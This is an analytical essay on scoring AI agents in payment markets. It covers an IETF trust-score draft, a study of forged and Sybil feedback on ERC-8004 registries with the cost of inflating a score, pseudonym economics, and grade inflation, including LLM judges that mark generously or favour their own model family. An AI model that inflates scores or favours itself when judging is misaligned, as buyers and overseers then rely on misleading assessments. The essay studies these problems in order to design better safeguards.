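In March 2026 Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI, a British company, proposed a trust score for AI agents that make payments. The proposal, *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026), is a draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Anyone can post such a working document, and posting one does not make it a standard. This version was due to expire in September 2026.

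The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to five things:

- **Code attestation:** whether someone has verified the agent's code against its declared specification.
- **Execution success:** the share of past transactions without an anomaly, dispute or reversal.
- **Behavioural consistency:** whether the agent's payments follow their usual pattern.
- **Operational tenure:** how long the agent has been registered and active.
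- **Anomaly history:** how few suspicious events the agent has had, and how minor they were.

An agent can then earn or lose up to 30 points for its conduct, and loses points if it is inactive for a month or more. The final score determines its spending limit per payment, which is $1,000 at 79 points and $50,000 at 80. An agent must wait at least 30 days at the lower level before moving up.

Sharif designed the score to help shops decide whether to accept an agent's payment, so it is a poor measure of the quality of an agent's work. Suppose a registry used it to rate contract reviewers anyway, and buyers disputed every wrong review. A reliable agent with full marks on the other four measures would score 0.2 × 92 + 80 = 98.4 before any bonus, and an unreliable one would score 0.2 × 55 + 80 = 91. Both would be in the top band, and with the full bonus both would score 100. An agent with no verified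 code could also reach the top band, since full marks on the other four measures come to 80.

A "Trust Authority" computes the scores. The draft's diagram shows AgentPass in this role, and Sharif's contact details include AgentPass's web address, so Sharif, who wrote the standard, would apparently also run the rating service. The draft doesn't specify who would pay for it. Anyone can look up a score for free, so agents' owners are an obvious source of income, and if they paid, this would be another issuer-pays arrangement.

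The draft hides the five separate marks from the public so that attackers can't find and target an agent's weakest measure. But the agent's owner can see them and has the most to gain from raising the score. Anyone can still look up an agent's success rate, number of transactions and days in operation. If buyers disputed every wrong review, a buyer of contract reviews would learn more from the success rate than from the total score.

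### How soon a bad rating comes to light

Raters of AI agents may risk more by inflating grades than credit rating agencies do. Bond defaults are rare and can come years after the rating, so investors learn slowly whether a rating was right, as Becker and Milbourn note. An unreliable AI contract reviewer, by contrast, makes a mistake in almost half of its reviews. If a rater claimed the reviewer was right 92% of the time, checking ten reviews would probably expose the claim. The reviewer would get four or more of the ten wrong 73% of the time, while an agent that really was 92% accurate would do so less than 1% of the time.

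An agent's rating is also easier to check than a bond's, because anyone can test the agent again but nobody can rerun the economy. If retesting raised the chance of exposure in the earlier example from 10% to 50%, the expected cost of inflating a grade would rise from $2,000 to $10,000. The rater would then stay honest even after a competitor had taken most of its future business.

A wrong review harms the rater's reputation only if somebody checks the work and publicises what they find. An operator can also blame a bad result on a recent update instead of the original rating.

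Ratings of rare safety failures have the same weakness as bond ratings. Suppose an agent leaks one document in every thousand jobs, and its customers notice one leak in ten. If the agent does 100 jobs a month, they would notice a leak about once every eight years. A rater could give the agent a top grade for privacy and collect fees for years before anyone had reason to object.

For such failures, someone has to check the rater's work before a disaster occurs. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from those who audit the companies developing the most advanced models. A similar body for agent ratings could examine how a rater tested for leaks, and whether it gave a top grade after 300 clean tests when that grade required 3,000.

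## Scores from past customers, and how cheaply they are forged

Customers test an agent every time they use it, so nobody has to pay an examiner. A customer score summarises feedback from people who say they have dealt with the agent. Because the score reflects real orders, an operator gains nothing by using its best model only for an exam.

But a score can only reflect what customers notice. They often miss mistakes and leaks, so they may be scoring only how well a review reads.

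### What a seller stands to lose

A public record also gives an operator a reason to behave well, because cheating one customer can cost it the others. Cheating doesn't pay if

one-time gain < chance that the record shows it × value today of the future income lost.

In the earlier example, the operator had no reason to steal a document worth less than $756, because it would lose a customer who brought in $84 a month. Suppose it has 20 such customers, and all of them would leave if one reported a theft. Their future orders are worth 20 × $756 = $15,120 today, so the operator gains from stealing a document only if the document is worth more than that. If the theft has only a 20% chance of being discovered, the limit drops to $3,024.

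Careless work is easier to deter. Switching to the cheap model for a month saves $6 on each of 20 reviews, or $120, but even a 1% chance of ruining the record costs about $151 on average.

These calculations assume that real customers write the feedback and that the operator can't escape a bad record by changing its agent's name. Suppose instead that it can return under a new name with 20 customers a month. Buyers pay $73.50 for a review from a seller with no record, and building a record takes three months. The operator then loses $18.50 per review for three months, or about $900 in today's money. Stealing a $1,000 document would then be profitable, even if everyone found out.

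### Who writes the feedback

The ERC-8004 registries opened on Ethereum in January 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback entry on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
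| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Entries with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as suspected fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged entries | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of raising an agent's score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. More than half of those on Ethereum had no description file, and 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, shared the same one-sentence description advertising a trading agent. The second row counts services listed in a file, so the share that would respond to a buyer may be even lower.

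Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet before a buyer can rely on it:

- **Common scale:** the scores that go into an average all measure the same thing in the same units.
- **Limited influence:** a few false scores can't move the average far.
- **Real dealings:** each score comes from someone who dealt with the agent.
- **Costly forgery:** manipulating the score costs more than the forger can gain.

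The registry met none of them. It lets reviewers enter almost any number under any label. On Ethereum, some reviewers using the label "review" seem to have scored out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 730 entries above 100 were labeled "revenues", so a buyer agent that averaged everything would be mixing dollar amounts with ratings.

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, so one extreme score can outweigh any amount of honest feedback. The most-rated agent had 1,552 scores averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. A rival could therefore ruin an honest seller's record for a few cents, which weakens the seller's reason to stay honest.

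Restricting scores to between 0 and 100 would help only a little. To raise an average *m* based on *n* scores to a target *t*, a forger needs about

*n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

scores of 100. Suppose an unreliable contract reviewer has 20 honest scores averaging 55. It needs 20 × 35/10 = 70 false ones to reach 90, which would cost 19 cents on Base. Passing as reliable would then earn it an extra $37 on every larger contract. Most real agents have so few scores that forgery is even easier, and the median agent needed just one false score to reach 90.

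Few reviewers showed any sign of having been customers. On Base, 93.8% had never made the kind of payment x402 uses, to an agent or anyone else. Some may have paid another way or used a free service, but a buyer can't check this from the feedback.

Forgery was also cheap compared with the money at stake. Among agents on Base whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of shifting a score. Past income is only a rough guide to what a forger could gain, but the gap is very large.

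### How the study identifies fake reviewers

Sybil identities are accounts that one party runs but presents as independent. To find them, Xiong and colleagues checked where each reviewer's account first got its money. A new blockchain account needs currency to pay transaction fees, and another account has to send it. When several reviewers' funding led back to one account, directly or through a chain of others, the researchers flagged all of those reviewers as suspected Sybils.

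This method can flag innocent reviewers. An exchange may send currency to thousands of unrelated customers from the same wallet, which would make them look like one person. Xiong and colleagues ignored funding from smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) but describe no such exception for exchanges' wallets. A platform that gives new users their first currency could cause the same error.

The study's own figures suggest that this may have happened. On Base, 669 feedback entries cited a code that matched a real x402 payment. All but one of these payments went into a single platform's escrow account, which holds the money until the job is done. Yet the method flagged 92.6% of entries that claimed proof of payment, the same share as for entries with no evidence. The data don't show whether operators were paying for jobs to review themselves or the method was flagging the platform's real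 customers.

Some groups of reviewers are much harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 entries, about three-quarters of all the feedback there. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The main method can miss groups like this because it ignores funding from smart contracts. The percentages of suspected Sybils could therefore be too high or too low, but coordinated accounts clearly wrote much of the feedback.

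Some of the suspicious feedback lowered scores instead of raising them. For Ethereum agents with a listed service and some unflagged feedback, removing the flagged entries typically lowered the score by 15.9 points, as one would expect if someone had been inflating it. On BNB Smart Chain, however, removing them typically raised scores by about nine points. Some of the accounts that left flagged feedback may have been filling the registry automatically rather than promoting particular sellers.

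### Leaving the filtering to others

Defenders of ERC-8004 can reply that it was never meant to produce a finished score. CryptoSlate describes the registry as a shared record from which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can each calculate their own. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification warns that unfiltered summaries are open to Sybil attacks, and its summary function requires the buyer's software to list which reviewers to count. The specification also calls for security in proportion to the value at risk, for tasks ranging from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis. A buyer with an important contract would want independent checks as well as customer feedback.

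Xiong and colleagues accept that the design is deliberate but say the other parts are missing. The expected services for rating reviewers do not yet exist. Filtering by label doesn't make scores comparable, because reviewers use the same label in different ways. Outside services that calculate scores have to start from the same unverified feedback. The registry for independent checks had no confirmed deployment on the main networks during the study.

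This answer is convincing for the registry as it stood in May 2026. A buyer agent that already knows some honest reviewers can make good use of a public record. But a filter can only remove bad feedback, and on two of the three blockchains, removing the suspicious entries left most rated agents with no feedback.

### Dropping a bad name

Even honest feedback doesn't deter an operator that can easily change its name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem on the early internet, where a person exposed as a fraud in one support group could join another under a new name.

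In their model, randomly matched players repeatedly face a prisoner's dilemma, and everyone can see what each name has done before. After each round, newcomers replace some of the players. If names are permanent, players can sustain almost complete cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But when players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer.

Established players can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer has to cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat it. A player who starts again under a new name then loses as much as it would gain by cheating, so established players keep their names and behave. But honest newcomers are treated the same way as returning cheats, because nobody can tell them apart.

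If a fraction α of the players leaves after each round, dues reduce the average payoff by about α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would give, which is 5% if a tenth leave and 11% if a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. For example, welcoming newcomers unless someone cheated in the previous round wouldn't work, because in a large population someone almost always did.

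In a market for contract reviews, newcomers could pay their dues by charging less. Suppose buyers pay a newcomer only $55 per review, the price for an unreliable seller. At 20 reviews a month, the newcomer earns $740 a month less than an established reliable seller. Over four months, that loss has a present value of about $2,290, enough to deter a $2,000 theft. An honest newcomer can afford this on larger contracts, where it still gets $55 for a reliable review that costs $8 to produce. On small ones, it would get only $5.50 for the same work and might never enter the market.

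Friedman and Resnick also note that newcomers' dues that benefit established players waste less than starting newcomers on low-stakes dealings. When a new seller offers a discount, the buyer gets what the seller gives up. When a buyer gives a new seller only small jobs, both lose the benefit of larger ones. Unlike a discount, though, small jobs limit the damage a bad seller can do.

### When a good record becomes a reason to cheat

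A seller with an excellent record has the most to lose by cheating, but also the most to gain, because customers trust it with more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this conflict. In the model, a seller attracts business through both its score and the amount of evidence behind that score. In each period, the seller's operator either works honestly and chooses how much effort to make, or cheats once and starts again with a worse record.

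Their result depends mainly on three quantities:

- *f*, the profit from each dollar of business before the cost of effort, if the seller is honest;
- θ, the share of each dollar that it could steal;
- β, how much it values next period's income relative to this period's.

When records change slowly and the seller has put down no deposit, a better record makes cheating more tempting if

θ > *f*/(1 − β).

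The right-hand side is what a dollar of business per period is worth to an honest seller over all periods, starting now. Suppose an agent handles customers' money, earns 6% honestly and could steal 70%. With a β of 0.9, each dollar of monthly business is worth 60 cents to an honest seller and 70 cents to a thief, so the temptation to steal grows with the business. With a β of 0.95, the same dollar is worth $1.20 to an honest seller, so a better record makes the seller safer to deal with.

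This condition shows only whether the temptation to cheat rises with the record. Whether cheating pays also depends on the cost of starting again under a new identity. Suppose a new identity costs $500 to set up and attracts only $100 of business a month, which makes it worth $54 to an honest operator with a β of 0.9. Starting again then costs a net $446. Stealing gains the operator 10 cents for each dollar of monthly business, so it pays once that business exceeds $4,460. Below that level the agent deals honestly and builds a clean record, which attracts the customers it will eventually steal from.

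The operator of the contract reviewer with 20 customers has a similar choice. The reviewer's public record deters the theft of one document worth less than $15,120, but the operator could steal one from each of the 20 customers in the same month. It would lose the same future business, so the limit per document falls back to $756. Acquiring more customers doesn't raise this limit, because the number of documents to steal grows as fast as the future business that would be lost.

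Gatta and colleagues also compare two ways for a seller to continue after cheating: taking a new name or keeping the old one with a damaged score. In their calculations, having to take a new name generally deters cheating better, because the seller loses more of its reputation. But one bad score does little damage to a long record. If 1,000 customers have given an average score of 95, a single zero lowers it to 94.9. A seller that can choose will take whichever option does it less harm, so raising the price of new names achieves little if a proven theft barely lowers its old score.

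The model leaves out forged feedback and assumes that cheating always damages the record. Gatta and colleagues solved it using values they chose rather than data from real agents, so it shows when a good record could become dangerous but not how often that happens.

### Copies, sold accounts and new models

Human sellers can change their names too, but software makes other tricks easier. An operator can run the same contract reviewer under ten names and build a record for each. If it splits its 20 customers evenly among the names and cheats under one, it loses two customers and keeps 18, so the future income at risk falls from $15,120 to $1,512. It can also keep spare identities with good records, so that starting again costs almost nothing.

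Copies create the opposite problem for an honest operator. A second copy of a proven agent does the same work as the first, but under a new name it has no record and has to earn trust as a newcomer.

Operators can also sell their records. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer. The registry clears the payment address on transfer, but the feedback stays with the identity, so a fraudster could buy a good name. On the *ERC-8004* discussion forum, a developer objected that agents sold as tokens "don't guarantee the same outcome when purchased or traded". But being able to sell a good name also gives an operator that plans to retire a reason to behave well until the end. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis that shows this effect.

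A record can become misleading even if the owner stays the same. Suppose a reviewer was right on 92 of its first 100 contracts, and the operator then switches to a model that is right 55% of the time. After 20 more contracts, the record still shows about 86% correct, even if customers catch every mistake. The audits described earlier might detect the switch. A buyer agent could also look only at recent scores, but luck and forgery affect an average of 20 scores more than an average of 120. Starting a new record after every update would be more accurate, but a seller that updates monthly would never build a long one.

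### Making forgery expensive

Xiong and colleagues recommend linking each score to a payment or a completed task that the registry can verify. This would stop strangers from posting scores for just a transaction fee. But an operator can pay itself and get the money back, as happened with a fifth of the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues traced. Only the part of the payment that the forger can't recover deters forgery. If a marketplace keeps 10% of each $92 fee, a false score costs $9.20 and the 70 scores in the earlier example cost $644. The unreliable reviewer would still earn that back after 18 contracts. A higher commission would deter more forgers, but honest sellers would pay it on every real sale.

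Linking scores to payments is also difficult. Several agents may share a wallet, and some platforms pass all payments through one escrow account, so the blockchain often doesn't show which agent a customer paid. CryptoSlate adds that if proof of payment is treated as proof of credibility, big spenders will look trustworthy. Genuine customers may also give overly generous scores, and requiring payment doesn't correct for that.

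A draft of the standard on an Ethereum site instead had the seller authorise a customer's feedback when it accepted the job. That would protect honest sellers from attacks by strangers, but a dishonest seller could still authorise feedback from its own accounts.

If the registry used the median, the middle score, one absurd number would hardly matter. But 21 false scores would still outnumber 20 honest ones and determine the median, and they would cost six cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting the combined influence of reviewers who share a funder. That rule would reduce the influence of genuine customers who happened to get their currency from the same exchange.

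Another option is to give more weight to reviewers with a link to the buyer, as in the payment system that Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) propose in *AgentValve*. An agent that is satisfied with a $10 purchase extends $10 of trust to the seller. Other buyers can pay that seller only if a chain of such trust connects them to it, and each payment ties up trust along the chain. That trust becomes available again if the buyer is satisfied, but is permanently lost if the buyer complains.

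If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to a group of fraudsters, honest buyers have no more than $20 at risk, even if the fraudsters invent thousands of customers who praise one another. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 false identities. It covers only payments, so it wouldn't help a buyer whose $50,000 contract leaked. The system also needs some founding members who are known to be honest. Approving a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, which is more than many x402 purchases are worth.

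AgentValve charges new sellers a non-refundable fee equal to the amount they are initially trusted with. A seller pays $92 to be trusted with one $92 order, so a fraudster that takes the money and disappears gains nothing. An honest seller earns back most of the fee on its first order.

Friedman and Resnick point out that any fixed entry fee can exclude poor participants without deterring rich ones. A $2,000 fee would deter a $2,000 theft, but an operator that expected to steal a $50,000 document would still pay it. A reliable reviewer with 20 orders a month would earn the fee back in five or six weeks, while one with two orders a month would need a year.

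They prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks who each person is and certifies one permanent pseudonym for them in a particular market. A blind signature lets the intermediary do this without seeing the pseudonym, so nobody learns whose it is. Anyone who trades without such a pseudonym looks suspicious, so in the model everybody gets one and almost full cooperation returns. Newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment at first, because buyers know that they aren't returning cheats.

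For AI agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the operator rather than the agent, so that all copies of the agent shared one record. A registry could also publish the operator's legal name, which would let cheated customers sue the operator. Honest newcomers would have to file paperwork and give up some privacy instead of charging low prices for months. That is probably a good trade for a business that reviews contracts, but a worse one for people who lack accepted documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as members of the online support groups for AIDS patients that Friedman and Resnick mention.

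One identity per operator is harder to enforce when operators are companies, because the owner of a company with a bad reputation can start another. The intermediary would have to identify the people behind each company, and a fraudster could still pay someone else to be listed as the owner.

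## Grade inflation: when nearly everyone scores high

Verified payments and permanent identities would keep most fake customers out of an agent's score. But real customers can also make a score useless by giving nearly every seller top marks. Grade inflation is a rise in scores without a matching rise in quality, which makes it harder to tell good sellers from bad ones.

Scores can become inflated without any cheating. Unlike forged ratings, inflated ones can all come from real customers. They can also be too high even when the seller publishes every one, whereas a seller that shops for ratings hides the low ones. Scores can also rise because quality improves. If every unreliable contract reviewer switched to a better AI model, top marks for all would be accurate, and buyers would have few differences left to detect.

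Most rating scales have a maximum, such as five stars or an A. Once the best sellers reach it, other sellers' ratings can catch up without those sellers getting any better. On a scale with no maximum, a general rise in ratings would be harmless, because buyers would learn that 110 now means what 100 used to mean.

### What an inflated top mark is worth

Suppose customers mark each contract review, and half of the sellers are reliable. On the larger contract, a single top mark is worth this much to the next buyer:

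| | Before inflation | After inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sellers earn a top mark | 80% of the time | 95% of the time |
| Unreliable sellers earn a top mark | 30% of the time | 90% of the time |
| Likelihood ratio of a top mark | 2.7 | 1.06 |
| Buyer's confidence that the seller is reliable | 73% | 51% |
| Most the buyer should pay | $81.91 | $74.00 |

A buyer that knew nothing about the seller would pay $73.50, so the inflated mark adds 50 cents. Even if every customer judged independently, the buyer would need about 18 inflated top marks in a row to learn as much as it once learned from one. A low mark is still a useful warning, because unreliable sellers get twice as many as reliable ones, but few sellers now get any.

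### How freelancers came to have five stars

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied ratings on a large website where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in four other online markets, including one for renting homes.

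To test whether ratings rose because the freelancers got better, Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the comments that the same employers wrote. They trained a program on early reviews to predict the stars from the words, then applied it to later reviews. Average ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 over ten years, but the program predicted only 4.25 from the later comments. By this measure, about a third of the rise came from happier employers and the rest from lower standards. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

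The share of the rise due to lower standards is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put it at 35–45% at least. Both figures may be too low, because employers' comments may also have become more flattering.

The website also asked employers for a private rating, which neither the freelancer nor future employers would see. Over nine months from June 2014, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly. When asked privately whether they would hire the freelancer again, about 15% of employers answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave more than four stars. Employers almost never praised a freelancer in private and criticised the same work in public.

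In March 2015 the website began showing each freelancer's average private rating to future employers. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so freelancers couldn't tell who had given which rating. The ratings started to rise at once, although the tone of the written comments hardly changed. The gap between ratings and comments grew by an average of only 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, but it was still widening. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) projected that at this rate the average rating would reach the maximum in about seven years.

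Freelancers couldn't identify their critics, so fear of retaliation is unlikely to explain the rise in ratings. Filippas and colleagues think many employers didn't want to damage someone's prospects. They concede that freelancers may also have started asking for good private ratings once those ratings mattered.

Their model of this behaviour has only two marks, good and bad. An employer who receives bad work gives it a good mark if

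*b* ≤ *c* × Δ*w*,

where *b* is the value the employer places on telling the truth, Δ*w* is the income a worker loses by getting a bad mark, and *c* is the share of that loss that the employer feels as its own. If all buyers of contract reviews were honest, a bad mark would cost a seller $17.58 on its next $100 contract. A buyer that felt a tenth of this loss would lie unless it valued honesty at more than $1.76.

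Filippas and colleagues also describe a spiral. As the average rating rises, four stars changes from praise into a warning, and employers become even more reluctant to give it. The basic model doesn't produce this spiral, because it has only two marks and so no middle mark whose meaning could change. As more buyers lie, good marks lose value and the cost of a bad mark falls, reaching $12.92 if nearly all of them lie.

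### Lower scores can be just as uninformative

Airbnb, the home-rental site, has tested two ways of getting more candid reviews. Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* explains that before 2014, Airbnb published each review immediately, so a host could answer a guest's bad review with a bad review of the guest. In the first experiment, Airbnb hid both reviews until both sides had submitted theirs or two weeks had passed. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, found that people then wrote more reviews, retaliated less and gave lower ratings. But the share of five-star reviews fell by only 1.2%, according to Filippas and colleagues, and guests were no better at avoiding bad hosts.

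In the second experiment, Airbnb offered guests a coupon for reviewing homes that had no reviews yet. Fradkin and Holtz (2022) report in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that the extra reviews were more negative on average, but guests' later stays at these homes were no better. In a post for Platform Papers, one of the researchers explains that the reviews written for a coupon were less closely related to quality than the voluntary ones.

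A fall in scores doesn't show that a reform has worked. If the share earning top marks fell from 95% to 75% among reliable contract reviewers and from 90% to 70% among unreliable ones, reliable reviewers would still be only 1.07 times as likely to earn them (the likelihood ratio). Buyers benefit only if unreliable sellers' scores fall further than reliable sellers' do.

### Why universities inflate grades

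A university can gain much more from flattering its students than an employer can from flattering a freelancer. In 2007 the economists William Chan, Li Hao and Wing Suen modelled employers who see many As from one school and can't tell whether it had a strong class or graded easily. The school can then help its mediocre students by giving some of them As, although this makes its good students' As worth less. Employers allow for the inflation and put some graduates in the wrong jobs, so the school would do better if it could commit to honest grading. In the model, inflation at one school also makes it easier for other schools to inflate their grades.

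Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz showed in 2010 that schools may blur their grades even when employers aren't fooled, because this can improve their students' average job placement. The operator of two contract reviewers, one reliable and one unreliable, could blur their grades for the same reason. If buyers hire only agents they expect to be right at least 70% of the time, accurate grades would get only the reliable one hired. If both had the same grade, buyers would expect each to be right 73.5% of the time and would hire both.

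In the late 1990s Cornell began publishing each course's median grade online, so that people could judge an A in context. But for years it didn't print the medians on transcripts, where employers would have seen them. The economists Talia Bar, Vrinda Kadiyali and Asaf Zussman found that students used the medians to choose leniently graded courses, which sped up grade inflation. A registry that published how generously each buyer agent scores sellers could have the same problem, because sellers would compete for the generous buyers.

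In 2004, Wellesley College capped the average grade in most introductory and intermediate courses at B+. Kristin Butcher, Patrick McEwan and Akila Weerapana compared the departments that had to lower their grades with those that already graded strictly. In the first group, grades bunched less at the top, but fewer students enrolled, racial gaps in grades widened, and students gave their professors lower ratings.

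Harvard's reform is newer and stricter. Its student handbook reserves an A for "extraordinary distinction", but by spring 2025 two-thirds of the letter grades at Harvard College were As, according to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. In an October 2025 report, Amanda Claybaugh, the dean of undergraduate education, argued that the college owed students grades that "send clear signals" to them and to employers. In May 2026 the faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit the number of As in a course to 20% of its students plus four. They also voted to award honours by students' average percentile rank instead of their average grade.

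The limit allows six As in a class of ten but only 34 in a class of 150, so students may seek out small classes, just as Cornell students sought out lenient ones. Harvard expects about a third of all grades to be As under the new rule. A-minuses remain unlimited, so grades could cluster there. Transcripts will omit percentile ranks, so employers won't see them. A history professor interviewed in GBH's *Harvard limits number of students who get A grades* (2026) asked why someone else should decide that exactly 20% of students will excel. The rules take effect in autumn 2027, so their effects are still unknown, and Harvard will reassess the limit after three years, according to CBS News.

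### How generously AI models mark

When a buyer agent scores a seller's work, a language model assigns the score. Some of the best evidence on how language models score work comes from scientific peer review, where researchers can compare the models' scores with those of human experts.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compares human reviewers' scores with those of three models from early 2026 on 300 papers submitted to a large AI conference. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were about as strict as the human reviewers, with a median of 6 out of 10 for accepted papers and 4 for rejected ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more generous, with medians of 8 and 6, but it still scored accepted papers higher. None of the models separated good papers from the best. Human reviewers gave a median of 6.5 to papers chosen for talks and 5.33 to those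 chosen for posters, while each model gave both groups the same median.

Older models did worse. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, compared human and AI scores for 50 papers. Human reviewers averaged 4.3 and GPT-5 averaged 6.8, but GPT-5's gap between accepted and rejected papers was still more than half the size of the human reviewers' gap. Llama 4 Scout and a Qwen3 model both averaged 7.9 and scored the rejected papers about as high as the accepted ones. A buyer could adjust for GPT-5's high scores, but no adjustment would make the other two models' scores useful.

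A generous mark may also come from careless reading. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in papers and gave the papers to two older models that anyone can download. The models found 12% of the errors, or 22% when instructed to check for contradictions. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models that judged feedback on faulty student programs. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so they were at most 1.33 times as likely to accept valid feedback as invalid feedback.

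Models also tend to favour their own work. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models answer 420 questions, then score their own and one another's answers. Most scored their own answers higher than the other models scored them. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged how AI agents handled customer complaints. Each favoured agents from its own model family, though GPT-5 did so the least. This could distort scores throughout an agent market, because most agents run on models from a few companies.

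Hiding the seller's identity may help. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task in which writing style couldn't reveal who had done the work. Judges that didn't know whose work they were scoring no longer favoured their own. When the work was labelled, judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's, even if the labels were false. In ordinary text, a model might still recognise its own style even without a label.

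Despite these biases, scores from other models can be informative. Margalit and colleagues found that these scores had a 0.90 correlation with accuracy on a test of factual questions, compared with 0.54 for the scores models gave themselves. But their correlation with a human's ratings of individual answers to the models' own questions was only 0.52. AI marking therefore seems better suited to ranking sellers over many jobs than to judging one contract review.

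### Which human causes apply to agents

A buyer agent's operator may have income to protect from an angry seller, even though the language model has none. ERC-8004 feedback records the reviewer's blockchain address, as Xiong and colleagues explain, so a seller can see which account criticised it and refuse that account's next order. An operator that depends on a few good sellers could tell its agent to rate them generously, though one that never expects to deal with a seller again has little to fear from criticising it.

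It is less clear whether models give high scores to avoid hurting the party being judged. None of the peer-review experiments varied how much a low score would hurt that party, so the high scores may have had other causes. An experiment like the freelance website's could test this by telling some judges that their scores are private and others that the scores will affect a seller's income.

The gradual fall in standards should be easier to prevent with AI raters. Employers learned from one another that four stars had become an insult, but the same model with the same instructions will score work next year much as it does this year. Its standards could still drift if its developer updates it or if its input includes other raters' scores.

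Marketplaces that grade AI agents have the same incentive to be generous as other competing graders. A marketplace that grades its sellers generously will attract more of them, and buyers can't easily tell whether its sellers are better or its grading is easier. Competition had a similar effect on credit ratings, which became more generous and less informative where Fitch gained market share.

AI graders also tend to make the same mistakes as one another, more so than human graders do. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 between the errors of judges in panels of MiniMax models, and above 0.94 in panels of Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.7, five judges provide only as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.7), or about 1.3, independent ones.

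### Better ways to score agents

**Ranking.** A buyer agent can compare two reviews of the same contract instead of grading one on its own. This removes the effect of general leniency, because the judge can't rank both first. When a reliable and an unreliable seller review the same contract, the reliable seller alone is right in 41% of cases and the unreliable seller alone in 4%. So if a competent judge finds only one review right, the odds are about nine to one that it came from the reliable seller.

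But the buyer has to pay for two reviews, and more than half the time both are right or both are wrong. The judge also has to be able to spot the mistake. A ranking doesn't show whether the best seller is good, and the order can depend on the ranking method. When Margalit and colleagues turned their scores into head-to-head contests, the resulting ranking correlated at only 0.76 with the one based on average scores.

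**Quotas.** If a registry gave a top mark to only a fifth of contract reviewers, all of them reliable, the mark would be very informative. But 60% of the reliable reviewers would go without it. Buyers would be only 37.5% sure that a reviewer without the mark was reliable, and would pay it about $69 instead of $92.

Quotas for each buyer would be even less fair, since a buyer that chose its sellers well would have to mark some good ones down. If each buyer got four extra top marks, like Harvard's four extra As, the quota wouldn't limit the many buyers that deal with only a few sellers.

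**Private feedback.** A marketplace could collect private scores and use them only to remove bad sellers. On the freelance website, private ratings were franker than public ones until the site published them. Buyers would have to trust the marketplace to act on scores they can't see, even against sellers that earn it a lot of commission. And if raters realise that a low score can get a seller removed, they may start giving generous scores again.

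**Correcting each rater's habits.** A marketplace can adjust for raters who are always strict or always lenient. Margalit and colleagues made this adjustment when ranking models, and no model moved more than two places. But their judges had all scored the same answers, which made strictness easy to measure. In a market, buyers rate different sellers, so a buyer who gives high ratings on average may be lenient or may have chosen good sellers.

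To tell these apart, the marketplace could give every grader some reviews that a lawyer has already checked. Suppose this shows that a grader accepts 96% of correct reviews and 75% of wrong ones. It would then approve 94% of a reliable seller's work and 87% of an unreliable seller's, which turns a gap of 37 points into one of 8. The marketplace can recover the true accuracy with

(approval rate − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75).

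Dividing by such a small number also magnifies the effect of luck, so the marketplace would need 11 to 17 times as many marked reviews as with a perfect grader. *Beyond Consensus* used a more elaborate correction based on a small set of human judgements, and its estimates of overall accuracy were off by at most 1.2%. But no correction can help if the grader gives everyone the same mark.

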